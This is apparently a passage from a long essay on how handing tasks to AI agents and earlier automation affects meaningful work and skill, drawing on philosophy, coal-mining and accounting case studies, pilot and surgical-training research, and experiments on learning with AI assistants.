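When the law firm handed drafting to an agent, it replaced the paralegal's work on a complex task and gave her the job of monitoring the agent, which is about the worst combination in the table. The firm could have used the same agent to amplify her work, for instance by having it look for weak points in briefs she had written.

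People may also judge the same change differently depending on whether they consider the goal of the work or their own contribution to it. Bankins and Formosa discuss AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. A scientist who thinks about the goal of curing diseases may find the work more significant than ever. She may then ask what she herself contributes, and the answer depends on whether she has moved to something comparably important. Even if she has, she may have spent years mastering experiments that the system has made unnecessary.

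These are predictions from theory, and Bankins and Formosa present several of them as questions for later research. They do cite one case in which moving from doing work to supervising it made the work less meaningful. Metro drivers who began supervising driverless trains gained administrative responsibility but found their work less significant, because passengers' safety no longer depended directly on them.

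Bankins and Formosa also cite an earlier analysis of workplace robots by Smids and colleagues (2020), which likewise found both threats and opportunities. It largely overlaps with their five dimensions but adds self-esteem and recognition, which are easy to overlook in an office. A lawyer who used to praise a paralegal for arguing a point well has less reason to praise her for a brief she only approved. A robot that takes over dull or heavy tasks could have the opposite effect if it leaves people with work that their colleagues notice.

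### Moving up a level, as programmers did

A more optimistic view is that people whose tasks go to machines move to a higher level of abstraction. Early programmers wrote instructions in the machine's own code. Compilers then took over that job by translating more readable languages into machine code, and programmers went on to build much larger systems. Perhaps paralegals will similarly stop writing briefs and start planning whole cases, while agents do the writing.

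This could be an improvement, because planning a case well may be a greater achievement than writing any one brief. Danaher and Nyholm also distinguish between people who supervise machines, people who maintain them and people who follow their orders. They think the risk to meaningful work differs between these roles, with supervisors keeping the most control.

However, programmers who use a compiler still decide what a program is for and how it should approach the problem, while an agent that drafts a brief may choose the arguments as well as the words. The comparison with compilers is a good one if the paralegal decides what to argue and the agent writes it up. If she only types in the name of the case and reads what comes back, she has given up the decisions that the programmers kept.

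There also has to be enough higher-level work for people to move into. The firm needs fewer people to plan cases than to draft documents, and its lawyers already do the planning. The higher-level work may not stay with people either, since Epoch AI already tests agents on its own regular work, including planning research projects.

Even someone who gets a better job may not want it. Schools have long promoted good teachers to run the school, and some miss teaching. A teacher can usually turn down the promotion and stay in the classroom, but a paralegal cannot keep drafting if the firm has given all the drafting to an agent.

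### The case for welcoming less work

Danaher has also argued, most fully in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), that losing paid work altogether could be good for people. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, reconstructs the argument, which holds that paid work is "structurally bad", with entrenched hierarchies and limited autonomy. The good things people get from it, such as excellence, community, status and a chance to contribute, are also available in hobbies, voluntary work and other leisure. People do less of these than they could because they have to earn a living. If machines removed that need, people could spend their time better.

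Susskind's *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) supports part of this by arguing that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people suppose and varies between workers and over time. Susskind suggests that people may find meaning in their jobs largely because they spend most of their time at work. Knell and Rüther (2023) argue that a life without wage work loses particular sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. Danaher is only partly optimistic, and worries that AI could eventually cut people off from moral and intellectual pursuits as well as work, leaving mainly games and the enjoyment of beauty.

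None of this is much help to someone who keeps the job and loses only its best part. The paralegal still works 40 hours a week for the same bosses. She still faces everything Danaher dislikes about employment, but has lost the part of the job that made up for it.

If anything, the argument gives her a reason to ask for shorter hours. Suppose the firm needs only the 11 documents a week that she used to write in 22 hours. Checking the agent's versions would take her five and a half hours, leaving sixteen and a half free. If she kept her full salary, she might well prefer this to drafting. But if the firm can sell 44 documents a week, it will want her to spend all 22 hours checking them. Otherwise, it may cut her pay along with her hours.

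A universal basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, would let people leave their jobs without the employer's agreement. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* doubts that automation will raise productivity enough to fund one that covers lost earnings, because much automation displaces workers without producing much more. It adds that this depends heavily on whether AI reaches general, human-level ability. The doubt weakens as agents become more capable, but greater capability does not determine who would receive the gains.

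The anthropologist David Graeber attacked the value of existing work more directly, describing "bullshit jobs" that seem pointless even to the people doing them. Handing over a task like that looks like a relief, and *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) turns the idea into a scale for rating individual tasks. Graeber's argument is a good reason to hand over the paralegal's data entry, but it gives little reason to hand over her drafting, which she did not find pointless.

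Graeber's complaint about pointless work could even count against the handover, because handovers can create such work. Approving 40 sound documents to catch the four bad ones is tedious but useful. If the system would send the documents out regardless, approving them is pointless, and a firm might introduce that step just to have a person's name on the file.

### Why other sources of meaning may not replace this one

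Scripter accepts that people can find meaning outside work but still thinks that losing work can do lasting damage. One reason is that, in present societies, a job gives people social standing and a way to contribute that an unemployed person will struggle to find elsewhere. This reason has little force for the paralegal, who still has her job and the standing that comes with it.

The other reason is personal, and it applies almost fully to the paralegal. Scripter draws on theories in which meaning comes from projects and identities that a person builds over many years. In Mortimer's theory, for example, work is meaningful because the worker is committed to it. Scripter adds that people cannot simply decide to be committed to something else. After fifteen years of learning to write briefs, she might agree that pottery is just as worthwhile and still not care about it. She may eventually find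 something that matters to her as much, but this can take a long time, and some people never do.

Scripter's account and the achievement-gap account differ on how much the next person the firm hires loses. Suppose she is a paralegal who arrives after the handover and has never drafted anything. She has no identity as a writer of briefs to lose, so on Scripter's account she has lost little. On the achievement-gap account she has still missed something, because her job offers her less to achieve than it would have five years earlier.

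This affects what the firm should do. If the harm is mainly to people who built their lives around a task, it will fade as they retire, and the firm could reasonably let them keep drafting while giving newcomers different work. If the harm is the lack of opportunity, it will continue for as long as the job doesn't offer that opportunity, and newcomers may never know what they are missing. Both accounts could be partly right, but the second seems harder to dismiss because people can be worse off for lacking things they have never had, such as an education.

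### When the customer is better off

So far the agent's brief has been as good as the paralegal's, but the argument changes if the agent does better work. Suppose a doctor loves reading scans but misses ten tumours in a thousand, while an agent misses six. Letting the doctor read the scans alone would mean four more missed tumours per thousand, and nobody's job satisfaction could justify that. The doctor might well agree, since anyone who values a task because it helps patients has a reason to give it up when someone or something else helps them more.

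Bankins and Formosa allow that less meaningful work may not be ethically worse overall if it brings other benefits, such as greater wellbeing for others. But the comparison has to include every realistic arrangement. If the doctor and the agent together miss only four tumours, patients are best served when the doctor keeps part of the task. Patients may also need doctors who stay in practice so that they can still read scans when the system fails.

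The benefit to customers is often just convenience. *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (Markus Rüther, Blog of the APA, 2025) suggests judging losses of meaningful work in four steps: identifying the task, specifying what kind of meaning has been lost, determining the extent of the loss, and weighing it against other values. The third step covers whether AI replaces all or part of the task, whether people keep some control, how many people are affected and whether the loss is permanent. Rüther expects gains in convenience or health to offset some losses, but thinks others may feel irreplaceable.

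The hard part is weighing an agent's benefits against the loss to the worker. Suppose an agent saves 5,000 customers nine minutes each per month, but one employee loses the part of her job she loved. The customers save 750 hours a month in total, far more than she works. People who think we should add up benefits across people will probably favour the agent, but those who think no number of trivial gains can outweigh a serious loss to one person may not. More information about the agent would not resolve this, because they disagree about how to compare people's interests.

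If the brief is no better and the firm charges the same, the client gains nothing. The saving goes to the partners, and the conflict is between them and the paralegal. A firm that justifies the handover by its benefit to clients should be able to show what that benefit was. Even a client who is glad of a quicker answer may be sorry to have nobody to talk to.

### Whether wanting a task gives someone a claim to it

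Bankins and Formosa argue that the main ethical theories all give organisations reasons to provide meaningful work. For Kantians, it lets people develop and use their capacity to reason. For many virtue ethicists, it is part of living well. Utilitarians can value it because it tends to improve wellbeing. These reasons are strong, but other considerations can outweigh them, and some workers would willingly give up meaning for more money or free time. For work that consists of minding the machine, Bankins and Formosa say the benefits would have to strongly outweigh the harm to workers.

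A firm can have a reason to provide meaningful work without having a reason to let someone keep a particular task. If it replaces the paralegal's drafting with twenty hours a week of meaningful work with clients, it may have done everything these theories require, even though she would still rather be drafting.

Her commitment adds something, but it probably cannot create a duty for her employer by itself, since someone might be just as devoted to filing paper that nobody will read. Her case is stronger if the firm recruited her to draft and encouraged her to spend years improving, because the firm then helped create the commitment it is now disregarding. That seems enough to entitle her to a say in the decision, time to adjust, and perhaps compensation. A right to veto the handover would be harder to defend, especially if clients would do better with the agent. Such a right would also be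 awkward to apply if two colleagues both wanted the remaining drafting.

Keeping a task does not always preserve its value. Nyholm, who teaches the ethics of AI in Munich, told Big Think that many students now read AI summaries instead of demanding texts, and that this makes teaching feel less meaningful. Nyholm still teaches, but these students have handed their part of the work to AI. A university guarantee that no agent would ever teach a seminar would not make them do the reading.

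## What earlier automation did to skilled work

Machines took over parts of skilled jobs long before AI agents existed. Researchers spent years studying some of the workplaces where this happened, and in several they could also see the outcome.

### One coal face, two ways of dividing the work

Coal miners once worked in small groups that organised themselves. Mechanised longwall mining, which takes the coal from a single long face, broke these groups up. Trist and Bamforth (1951) argued in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* that safety and productivity had depended on the old groups, and that anyone who introduces a technology has to design the social side of the work along with it.

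But the machinery and the division of labour had changed together, so it was hard to tell which had done the damage. Trist, Higgin and colleagues separated the two in *Alternative Work Organizations* by comparing faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar haulage. Each face ran on a daily cycle of three shifts. Men undercut the coal with electric machines, drilled it and blasted it loose. Fillers on the next shift shovelled it onto a conveyor and put up roof supports. Pullers then moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels.

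On the "conventional" coal face, each man did one task, and the men belonged to 14 groups with separate pay. The men on the "composite" face formed a single team, shared their pay equally and decided among themselves who did what.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38 | 41 |
| Main tasks per worker | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Face time spent outside the normal cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
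| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The conventional groups made work for one another. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal that the fillers then had to dig out. The fillers left an average of 11% of the coal for the pullers. The men spent a quarter of all time at the face on extra work that other groups had created, and nobody objected, because they were paid for it. When the roof was bad, the same one or two groups always bore the strain, whereas the composite team could share it. Trist and colleagues think this helps explain the difference in absence.

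The miners' new freedom took away part of their supervisors' jobs. First-line supervisors on the conventional face spent much of their time bargaining over a price list with 170 items, but the composite face needed only seven. Some felt at first that their jobs had vanished. Most found a new role in safety and planning, but one of the three officials above them was no longer needed.

Pay complicates the comparison, since men who share their earnings have a reason to help one another whatever tasks they do. A second comparison partly addresses this, because it involves two composite teams that worked next to each other in the same pit under the same pay agreement. The men in one team mostly stuck to a single main task, while the men in the other rotated. The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. Its absence rate was 8%, against 10% in the other team and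 12% in the whole pit. When the seam deteriorated and the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team that stuck to its tasks but barely changed in the rotating team.

Each comparison involves only two teams, and Trist and colleagues say the first can establish the direction of the effect but not its size. Absence is also only an indirect sign of what the miners thought of their work. Still, the mines are a real case of what the earlier worked example assumed, in which the same agent left an employee with either 10 or 25 valued hours depending on how the firm used the time the agent freed.

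### Braverman's thesis and the evidence on average skill

Harry Braverman thought managers usually and deliberately chose the arrangement that was worse for workers. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that management uses technology to separate planning work from doing it. A few planners then hold the knowledge and everyone else follows instructions, which makes those workers cheaper to hire and easier to control. According to *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*, Braverman saw a general loss of skill and control in twentieth-century work, even as jobs appeared safer, cleaner and more automated.

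The conventional coal face fits this description well, since each worker did a single task and officials did all the coordinating. The composite face used the same machinery but left the coordinating to the miners, and it produced more. The separation was therefore neither required by the technology nor better for output. Negotiations over the composite arrangement took a year, and a wish for control may explain some of management's reluctance. But when Trist and colleagues first presented their figures for the conventional face, managers did not believe that the organisation of the team could be causing the delays. They had come to regard that level of performance as natural.

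In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Attewell (1987) raised theoretical, empirical and methodological objections to the deskilling thesis. The most damaging evidence came from researchers who independently measured the skill that jobs required, for instance with official dictionaries of occupations. They found no general fall in skill, and most found a modest rise.

Average skill can rise even when many jobs become less skilled, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a printing firm employs ten typesetters whose work requires a skill of 6 out of 10. New machines reduce this to 4, and the firm hires ten software specialists whose work requires 9. The average rises from 6 to 6.5, yet every typesetter now has a less skilled job. Braverman considered that a sizeable minority might lose skill while the average rose, and this weaker claim has held up better. It agrees with Autor and Thompson's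 finding that some occupations lost their expert tasks while others lost their simple ones.

The part about motive is harder to generalise. Managers sometimes want their staff to keep a skill and lose it anyway.

### How an accounting firm forgot a task

This happened at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls the firm AccComp. The researchers were studying how automation affected accountants in general, and discovered by chance that some staff were struggling to do part of their job without software. Between 2016 and 2020 they held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two managers at the company that made the software.

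The task was to account for fixed assets, such as the cars, buildings and machinery that a client keeps for years. Accountants write off the cost of each asset gradually, a process called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the tax and accounting rules can give different figures, so somebody has to track the difference. Otherwise it builds up over the years and becomes very hard to trace. There is little official guidance, and people mostly learn the task by doing it.

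In 2008 AccComp bought software that produced a report laid out like the tax form once an accountant had entered an asset's price and a depreciation method. It saved the accountants a great deal of tedious work, and they were more satisfied with their jobs. The firm also took some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, and AccComp appointed one accountant as its "key user", who attended outside courses and then trained the others.

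The trouble began because the software rarely made mistakes. The tax office used to query reports regularly, but now it seldom had reason to, so the accountants had fewer occasions to think about the rules. They rarely opened the explanations, and they stopped checking reports before sending them, although they were still legally responsible for them. Amy, one of the accountants, often stopped listening in training sessions because the software already handled whatever the trainer was describing. When the tax office did ask a question, her colleague Mary copied the software's suggested answer into the reply.

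Their managers relaxed as well. The work was getting done faster and without visible errors, so AccComp merely encouraged most accountants to attend training and never tested whether they could still do the task.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a set of loops. People can make a burdensome task easier by getting better at it or by relying on software. Software helps immediately, whereas skill takes time to build. But people who rely on the software pay less attention, so their skill declines and the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them even more reason to rely on the software. In a second loop, managers see good results and stop insisting on training, and neither they nor the people doing the task have an obvious reason to change course.

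In 2015 AccComp withdrew the software because senior managers wanted one standard system for all accounting. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. The key user, who was unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it and some accountants had not known it needed doing. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the old software's maker to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports.

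The accountants asked for the automatic functions back. Their managers refused, saying accountants should have this knowledge themselves. To relearn the task, the accountants looked up old client records in the retired software, extracted its spreadsheets and tried to work out how it had reached its results. They also studied tax law, consulted colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. AccComp ran workshops and sent them on outside courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skill was clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some repetitive steps again, but expected each team to keep the knowledge needed to do the task.

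The evidence is limited because only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill, and the researchers relied on what these people remembered instead of testing them. Amy and Mary had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so some of what looks like forgotten skill was never learned. One case also doesn't show how common such losses are, especially since firms have good reason not to tell outsiders about them.

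The case supports the premise that lost practice makes a handover hard to reverse. The firm still reversed its handover within about two years, though under some favourable conditions. The managers insisted on it, the old software was still there to consult, and its maker could help. The case provides much less evidence about the loss of valued work, because the accountants were glad to be rid of the task and wanted the software back.

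### Which flying skills pilots kept

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured what pilots could still do in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, whereas the accountants could only describe what they had lost. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, into a Boeing 747-400 simulator and turned off different automatic systems while the pilots flew.

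Some of the tests covered hand-eye skills, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. Yet the group flew fairly well without either. During the arrival phase they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities, missed the assigned speed 7 times and missed the altitude 5 times. With full automation the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant.

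Partial automation sometimes produced worse results than either full automation or manual work. When pilots had to abandon a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets if they flew by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with the flight director off.

The thinking part of the job caused much more trouble. A computer normally keeps track of where a 747 is on its route and what comes next. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate without it, but none of them still practised. When Casner and colleagues took it away:

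- 4 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart
- 7 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing
- 3 descended below the minimum permitted altitude
- 6 failed to fly the heading published for an abandoned landing

Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Almost all of the pilots could still tune the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what to do next.

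Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments go wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem when the altimeter began to lag, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on, and 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. But pilots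 who find it hard to concentrate might make more errors for that reason alone, and correlations from 16 people are imprecise.

The study also did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so it does not directly show a decline in their skills. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer supports the inference of a decline. They trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of a flight.

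This is discouraging for office work, which involves very little hand-eye skill. A paralegal who stops drafting will still type as well as ever, but to check a brief she needs skills closer to those the pilots lost: knowing where the argument has got to, what has to come next, and what to do when two sources disagree. The pilots' regulations already treat the two kinds of skill differently. They let a pilot fly in good visibility, without passengers, after a gap of almost two years, but allow a gap of only six months for flying on instruments.

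### When an expert no longer needs a trainee

An organisation can also run short of a skill because beginners never acquire it, even if its experts keep it. Matt Beane found this in hospitals that had bought surgical robots, and described it in *Shadow Learning* (2018). Beane spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals, observing 478 hours of surgery across 94 operations, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Beane then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

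In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon needs a second person's hands inside the patient. A trainee fills this role and takes on more of the operation over the years. In robotic surgery, as Beane explains in The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient and controls four mechanical arms. The trainee either removes smoke and fluid at the bedside or watches from a second console, waiting for a turn. Trainees got much less practice, and a surgeon who saw a mistake could take control away from them completely. Many finished their training legally entitled to perform robotic surgery but without enough skill to do it well.

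A minority of trainees did learn, by going against the norms of their training. Some specialised in robotic surgery at medical school and neglected their general training. Others spent long hours on simulators and watching recorded operations, at a time when their profession valued practice on real patients. Many also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals did not forbid or punish any of this. But the trainees who succeeded became narrow specialists, although most were heading for jobs that required general skills. They also got more time at the console because they were already good, which left less for other trainees.

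These results come from one researcher's observations and interviews, so they are better evidence of how trainees lost practice than of how much surgical skill fell. But the change is large in scale. US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining light shadow learning*.

In robotic surgery, the surgeon still controlled every movement and, if anything, did more of the work personally. Trainees lost the chance to practise because one person could now do what used to take two. An AI agent could have the same effect in a law firm without replacing any of the lawyers' own tasks. If a lawyer used to hand research to a junior for lack of time, and now does it alone because an agent makes it quick, the lawyer may enjoy the new arrangement even though the junior may never learn to research. Asking experienced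 staff whether AI has improved their work would not reveal this loss.

### Robots and meaning across European industries

Case studies like these do not show whether automation makes work less meaningful in general. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combines surveys of workers with data on industrial robots in 14 industries and 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021. Meaningfulness here means how workers see their own work, as *Robots make your work less meaningful*, published by Brookings, explains. The study also uses instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate changes in robot use that do not stem from the working conditions under study.

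Doubling the use of robots reduced the meaningfulness of work by 0.9% and workers' autonomy by 1%. These effects are small, but industries differ enormously in how many robots they use. HCAMag's *Robots reduce meaningfulness, autonomy* reports the researchers' extrapolation that if food and drink manufacturers used as many robots as car makers do, meaningfulness would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%.

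The average also covers people whose work the robots hardly changed. If a doubling affected only one worker in ten, an average fall of 0.9% would mean a fall of about 9% for those affected. Anyone who lost a job to a robot no longer counts as one of the industry's workers, so the figures may leave out some of the people most affected.

An earlier version of the paper, *Robots, meaning, and self-determination*, which covered 13 industries, found that robots harmed every aspect of work quality it measured except workers' sense of competence. AccComp's accountants would probably have reported no loss of competence either, since they had no worries about it until someone removed the software. People know whether they feel less free or find their work less worthwhile, so a survey can measure that, but it is a poor way to find out whether they could still do a task they no longer perform.

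The fall in meaningfulness did not differ detectably between routine and cognitive work, or by education, age or sex. That makes it a little more plausible that something similar could happen in offices. However, every industry in the study uses robots, and a robot that welds car bodies changes a job very differently from an agent that drafts documents.

### Where AI agents differ from earlier machines

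Most earlier machines carried out fixed procedures. A factory robot repeats a programmed movement, and AccComp's software applied a set of tax rules. An agent can also decide what a brief should argue. Some earlier systems also took on work that needs judgement, since choosing the right depreciation requires some interpretation and a flight computer does part of the pilots' planning. The accounting and cockpit cases are therefore more useful than the coal faces for understanding agents, at least on the question of skill. The coal faces remain the clearest evidence that the same equipment can leave people with very different jobs.

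If an agent takes over judgement, the lost skill could be harder to recover. The accountants relearned their task partly by working backwards from the old software's spreadsheets. A paralegal could read hundreds of an agent's briefs and see which arguments it chose, but she would not find a formula to apply to the next case. She might be able to ask the agent to explain its choices and set her exercises, which would be an advantage over depreciation software. However, AccComp's software also offered explanations, and the accountants ignored them for seven years because they had no immediate need to understand.

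When software took over depreciation at AccComp, its staff still had plenty of other accounting to do, much of it requiring more judgement. An employee who hands over drafting today may find that the agent can do the more demanding work as well. Earlier automation is therefore weak evidence that people will keep finding better tasks to move into, and the modest rise in average skill that researchers found for the twentieth century may not continue.

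Agents are also less reliable than the depreciation software was, though perhaps only temporarily. The accountants stopped checking because the software was almost always right. Agents in late 2026 still fail on many substantial projects, which gives people a reason to stay alert. If agents become as dependable as that software, the conditions that led to AccComp's problem will be more common, and fewer people will notice.

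By then, some of the lost skills may not be worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people can safely forget skills that technology has made truly obsolete, such as changing gear by hand in a car that does it automatically. A firm that lets its staff forget how to draft assumes that drafting is one of these skills, and that the firm will always have an agent it can afford and wants to use. AccComp unknowingly made a similar assumption, which proved wrong when its own managers decided to tidy up their software.

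## Experiments on skill, motivation and ownership

Nobody tested AccComp's accountants before their software arrived, or the 747 pilots before they came to rely on a navigation computer, so it is hard to say how much skill either group lost. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because the people who work with AI and those who work without it start out roughly alike. Researchers have run such experiments on skill, motivation and psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own.

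### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code, with web search and written instructions. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

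According to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the study, the AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the 17-point gap may be slightly too high. The AI users finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, which means working out why code fails. The AI users failed to pick up this skill, which people need when they check an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest there because people learn from their own mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one.

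Inexperience does not explain the result. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The AI users seem to have been partly aware of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some commented that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. AccComp's accountants lacked this awareness, perhaps because they were not tested.

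Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Pattern | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
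| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. These averages don't establish that a firm could keep the assistant, tell people to ask for explanations, and lose nothing.

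The groups are far too small to show whether asking for explanations protects learning, and the highest-scoring group had only two people. Participants also chose their own patterns, so those who asked good questions about concepts might have learned Trio quickly anyway. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns do not show cause and effect. To test this, researchers would have to assign some people to ask for explanations.

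Within 35 minutes, the four people in the second row went from asking a question or two to handing over everything. This is the same sequence of small handovers as in the law firm, over a shorter time, although four people doing it once is only an illustration.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts as obvious that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but disputes the idea that AI doesn't save time. Nine of the 26 AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer and didn't improve their scores. He calculates that the AI users were 25% faster when those who mostly retyped are excluded. He also points out that a faster programmer does more tasks, and so may learn more overall despite learning less from each.

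A rough calculation suggests that the AI users' speed did not make up for learning less from each task. Goedecke's own example is someone who learns 75% as much per task, which happens to match the ratio between the two groups' scores. That person would have to do a third more tasks to learn as much overall, but the AI users were only fast enough to do about 9% more in the same time. The four who had the AI write everything scored 58% as much as the group without AI, so they would have needed to do about 70% more tasks, and their speed allowed about 28% more. Quiz scores are a crude measure of learning, and a second task may teach something the first did not, but the AI users would still have to be much faster to make up the loss. An agent that finished the job in two minutes would be fast enough, but it would also leave the programmer very little of each task to learn from.

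Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage than their chat assistant because people take even less part in the work. This is a reasonable guess based on the first row of the table, but they did not test it. The model they used was also already old when the paper appeared.

### Larger trials with fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited far more people, 1,222 across three experiments, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They noted that most earlier evidence of lost skill came from small samples or from observational studies, such as one of doctors performing colonoscopies.

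In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer cost them money. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 73% for the others. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign that they were less willing to persist.

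The researchers acknowledged a flaw in this comparison. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The group without AI therefore lost many of its weakest members, while similar people remained in the group with AI.

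The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared. It was also larger, with 585 people in the final analysis. The AI users solved 71% of the last three problems and the others solved 77%, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 16 in the first experiment. The AI users skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment tested 168 people on reading comprehension. The AI users answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The AI users therefore performed worse unaided in all three experiments and were clearly less persistent in two.

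As with the programmers, how people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The 37 people who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%. If the groups differed only in their use of the AI, these 37 should have scored about the same as people who never had it. They scored 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and three easy questions had not been enough to show it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

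Part of the gap must come from practice, because adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes and the people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems themselves. The skipping suggests that willingness also played a part, and Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for it. After seeing a problem solved in seconds, people may feel that doing one by hand takes unreasonably long. And people who never struggle with a problem may not find out that they can solve it. Either would make people more inclined to hand over the next problem, just as AccComp's accountants had more reason to use their software as they became less able to work without it.

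The online setting adds some uncertainty because Liu and colleagues could only ask people not to use other AI tools. Shen and Tamkin made the same request in their early trials, and about a third of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. After a stronger warning, about a quarter still did. How such cheating would affect Liu and colleagues' results depends on which group did more of it, which is unknown.

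### Going back to working alone

In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Wu and colleagues gave people ordinary office writing tasks, such as a Facebook post, a performance review or an email welcoming a new colleague, and asked them about their motivation. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary, AI improved what people wrote, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task by themselves. People who went back to working alone also reported more boredom and less intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake.

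This has at least two possible explanations. Working with AI might leave people less engaged in general, which they notice only when they have to do everything themselves. Or the AI-assisted task might be pleasant enough but make writing alone feel slow afterwards. If the second explanation is right, a paralegal who spends her mornings working with a fast agent could enjoy her unaided afternoon work less than she used to, even though that work hasn't changed. Handing some tasks to an agent could then reduce the value of the tasks people keep. But few people care deeply about writing a second Facebook post, and a contrast in speed might not be enough to spoil work that someone loves.

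Fortune (2025) lists the researchers' suggestions for employers. One is to have the AI draft only an outline of a performance review, which the manager then fills in and adapts. Another is to make sure the tasks people do alone are engaging.

The results were slightly different for the programmers learning Trio. Both groups said they had enjoyed the work, even though the AI users learned less. An employee might therefore be content with an arrangement that leaves her less skilled, and a survey of enjoyment would not reveal the problem.

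Much of the work that remains after a handover is checking or improving what the AI has made. Brookings describes an experiment in which participants worked with advertising slogans and judged the same slogans more harshly when they were labelled as AI-made. The label slightly reduced how meaningful participants found the task, and it reduced their effort considerably more. Participants did not work with an AI system, so neither its speed nor its mistakes can explain the result.

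This is close to the position of Maya, the copywriter who used to invent slogans and now checks a machine's. If people try less hard because they believe a machine did the creative part, better AI won't solve the problem. A firm could remove the label, but Maya would still know where the slogans come from. Her reduced effort would also matter to customers, who depend on the checker to catch the machine's mistakes.

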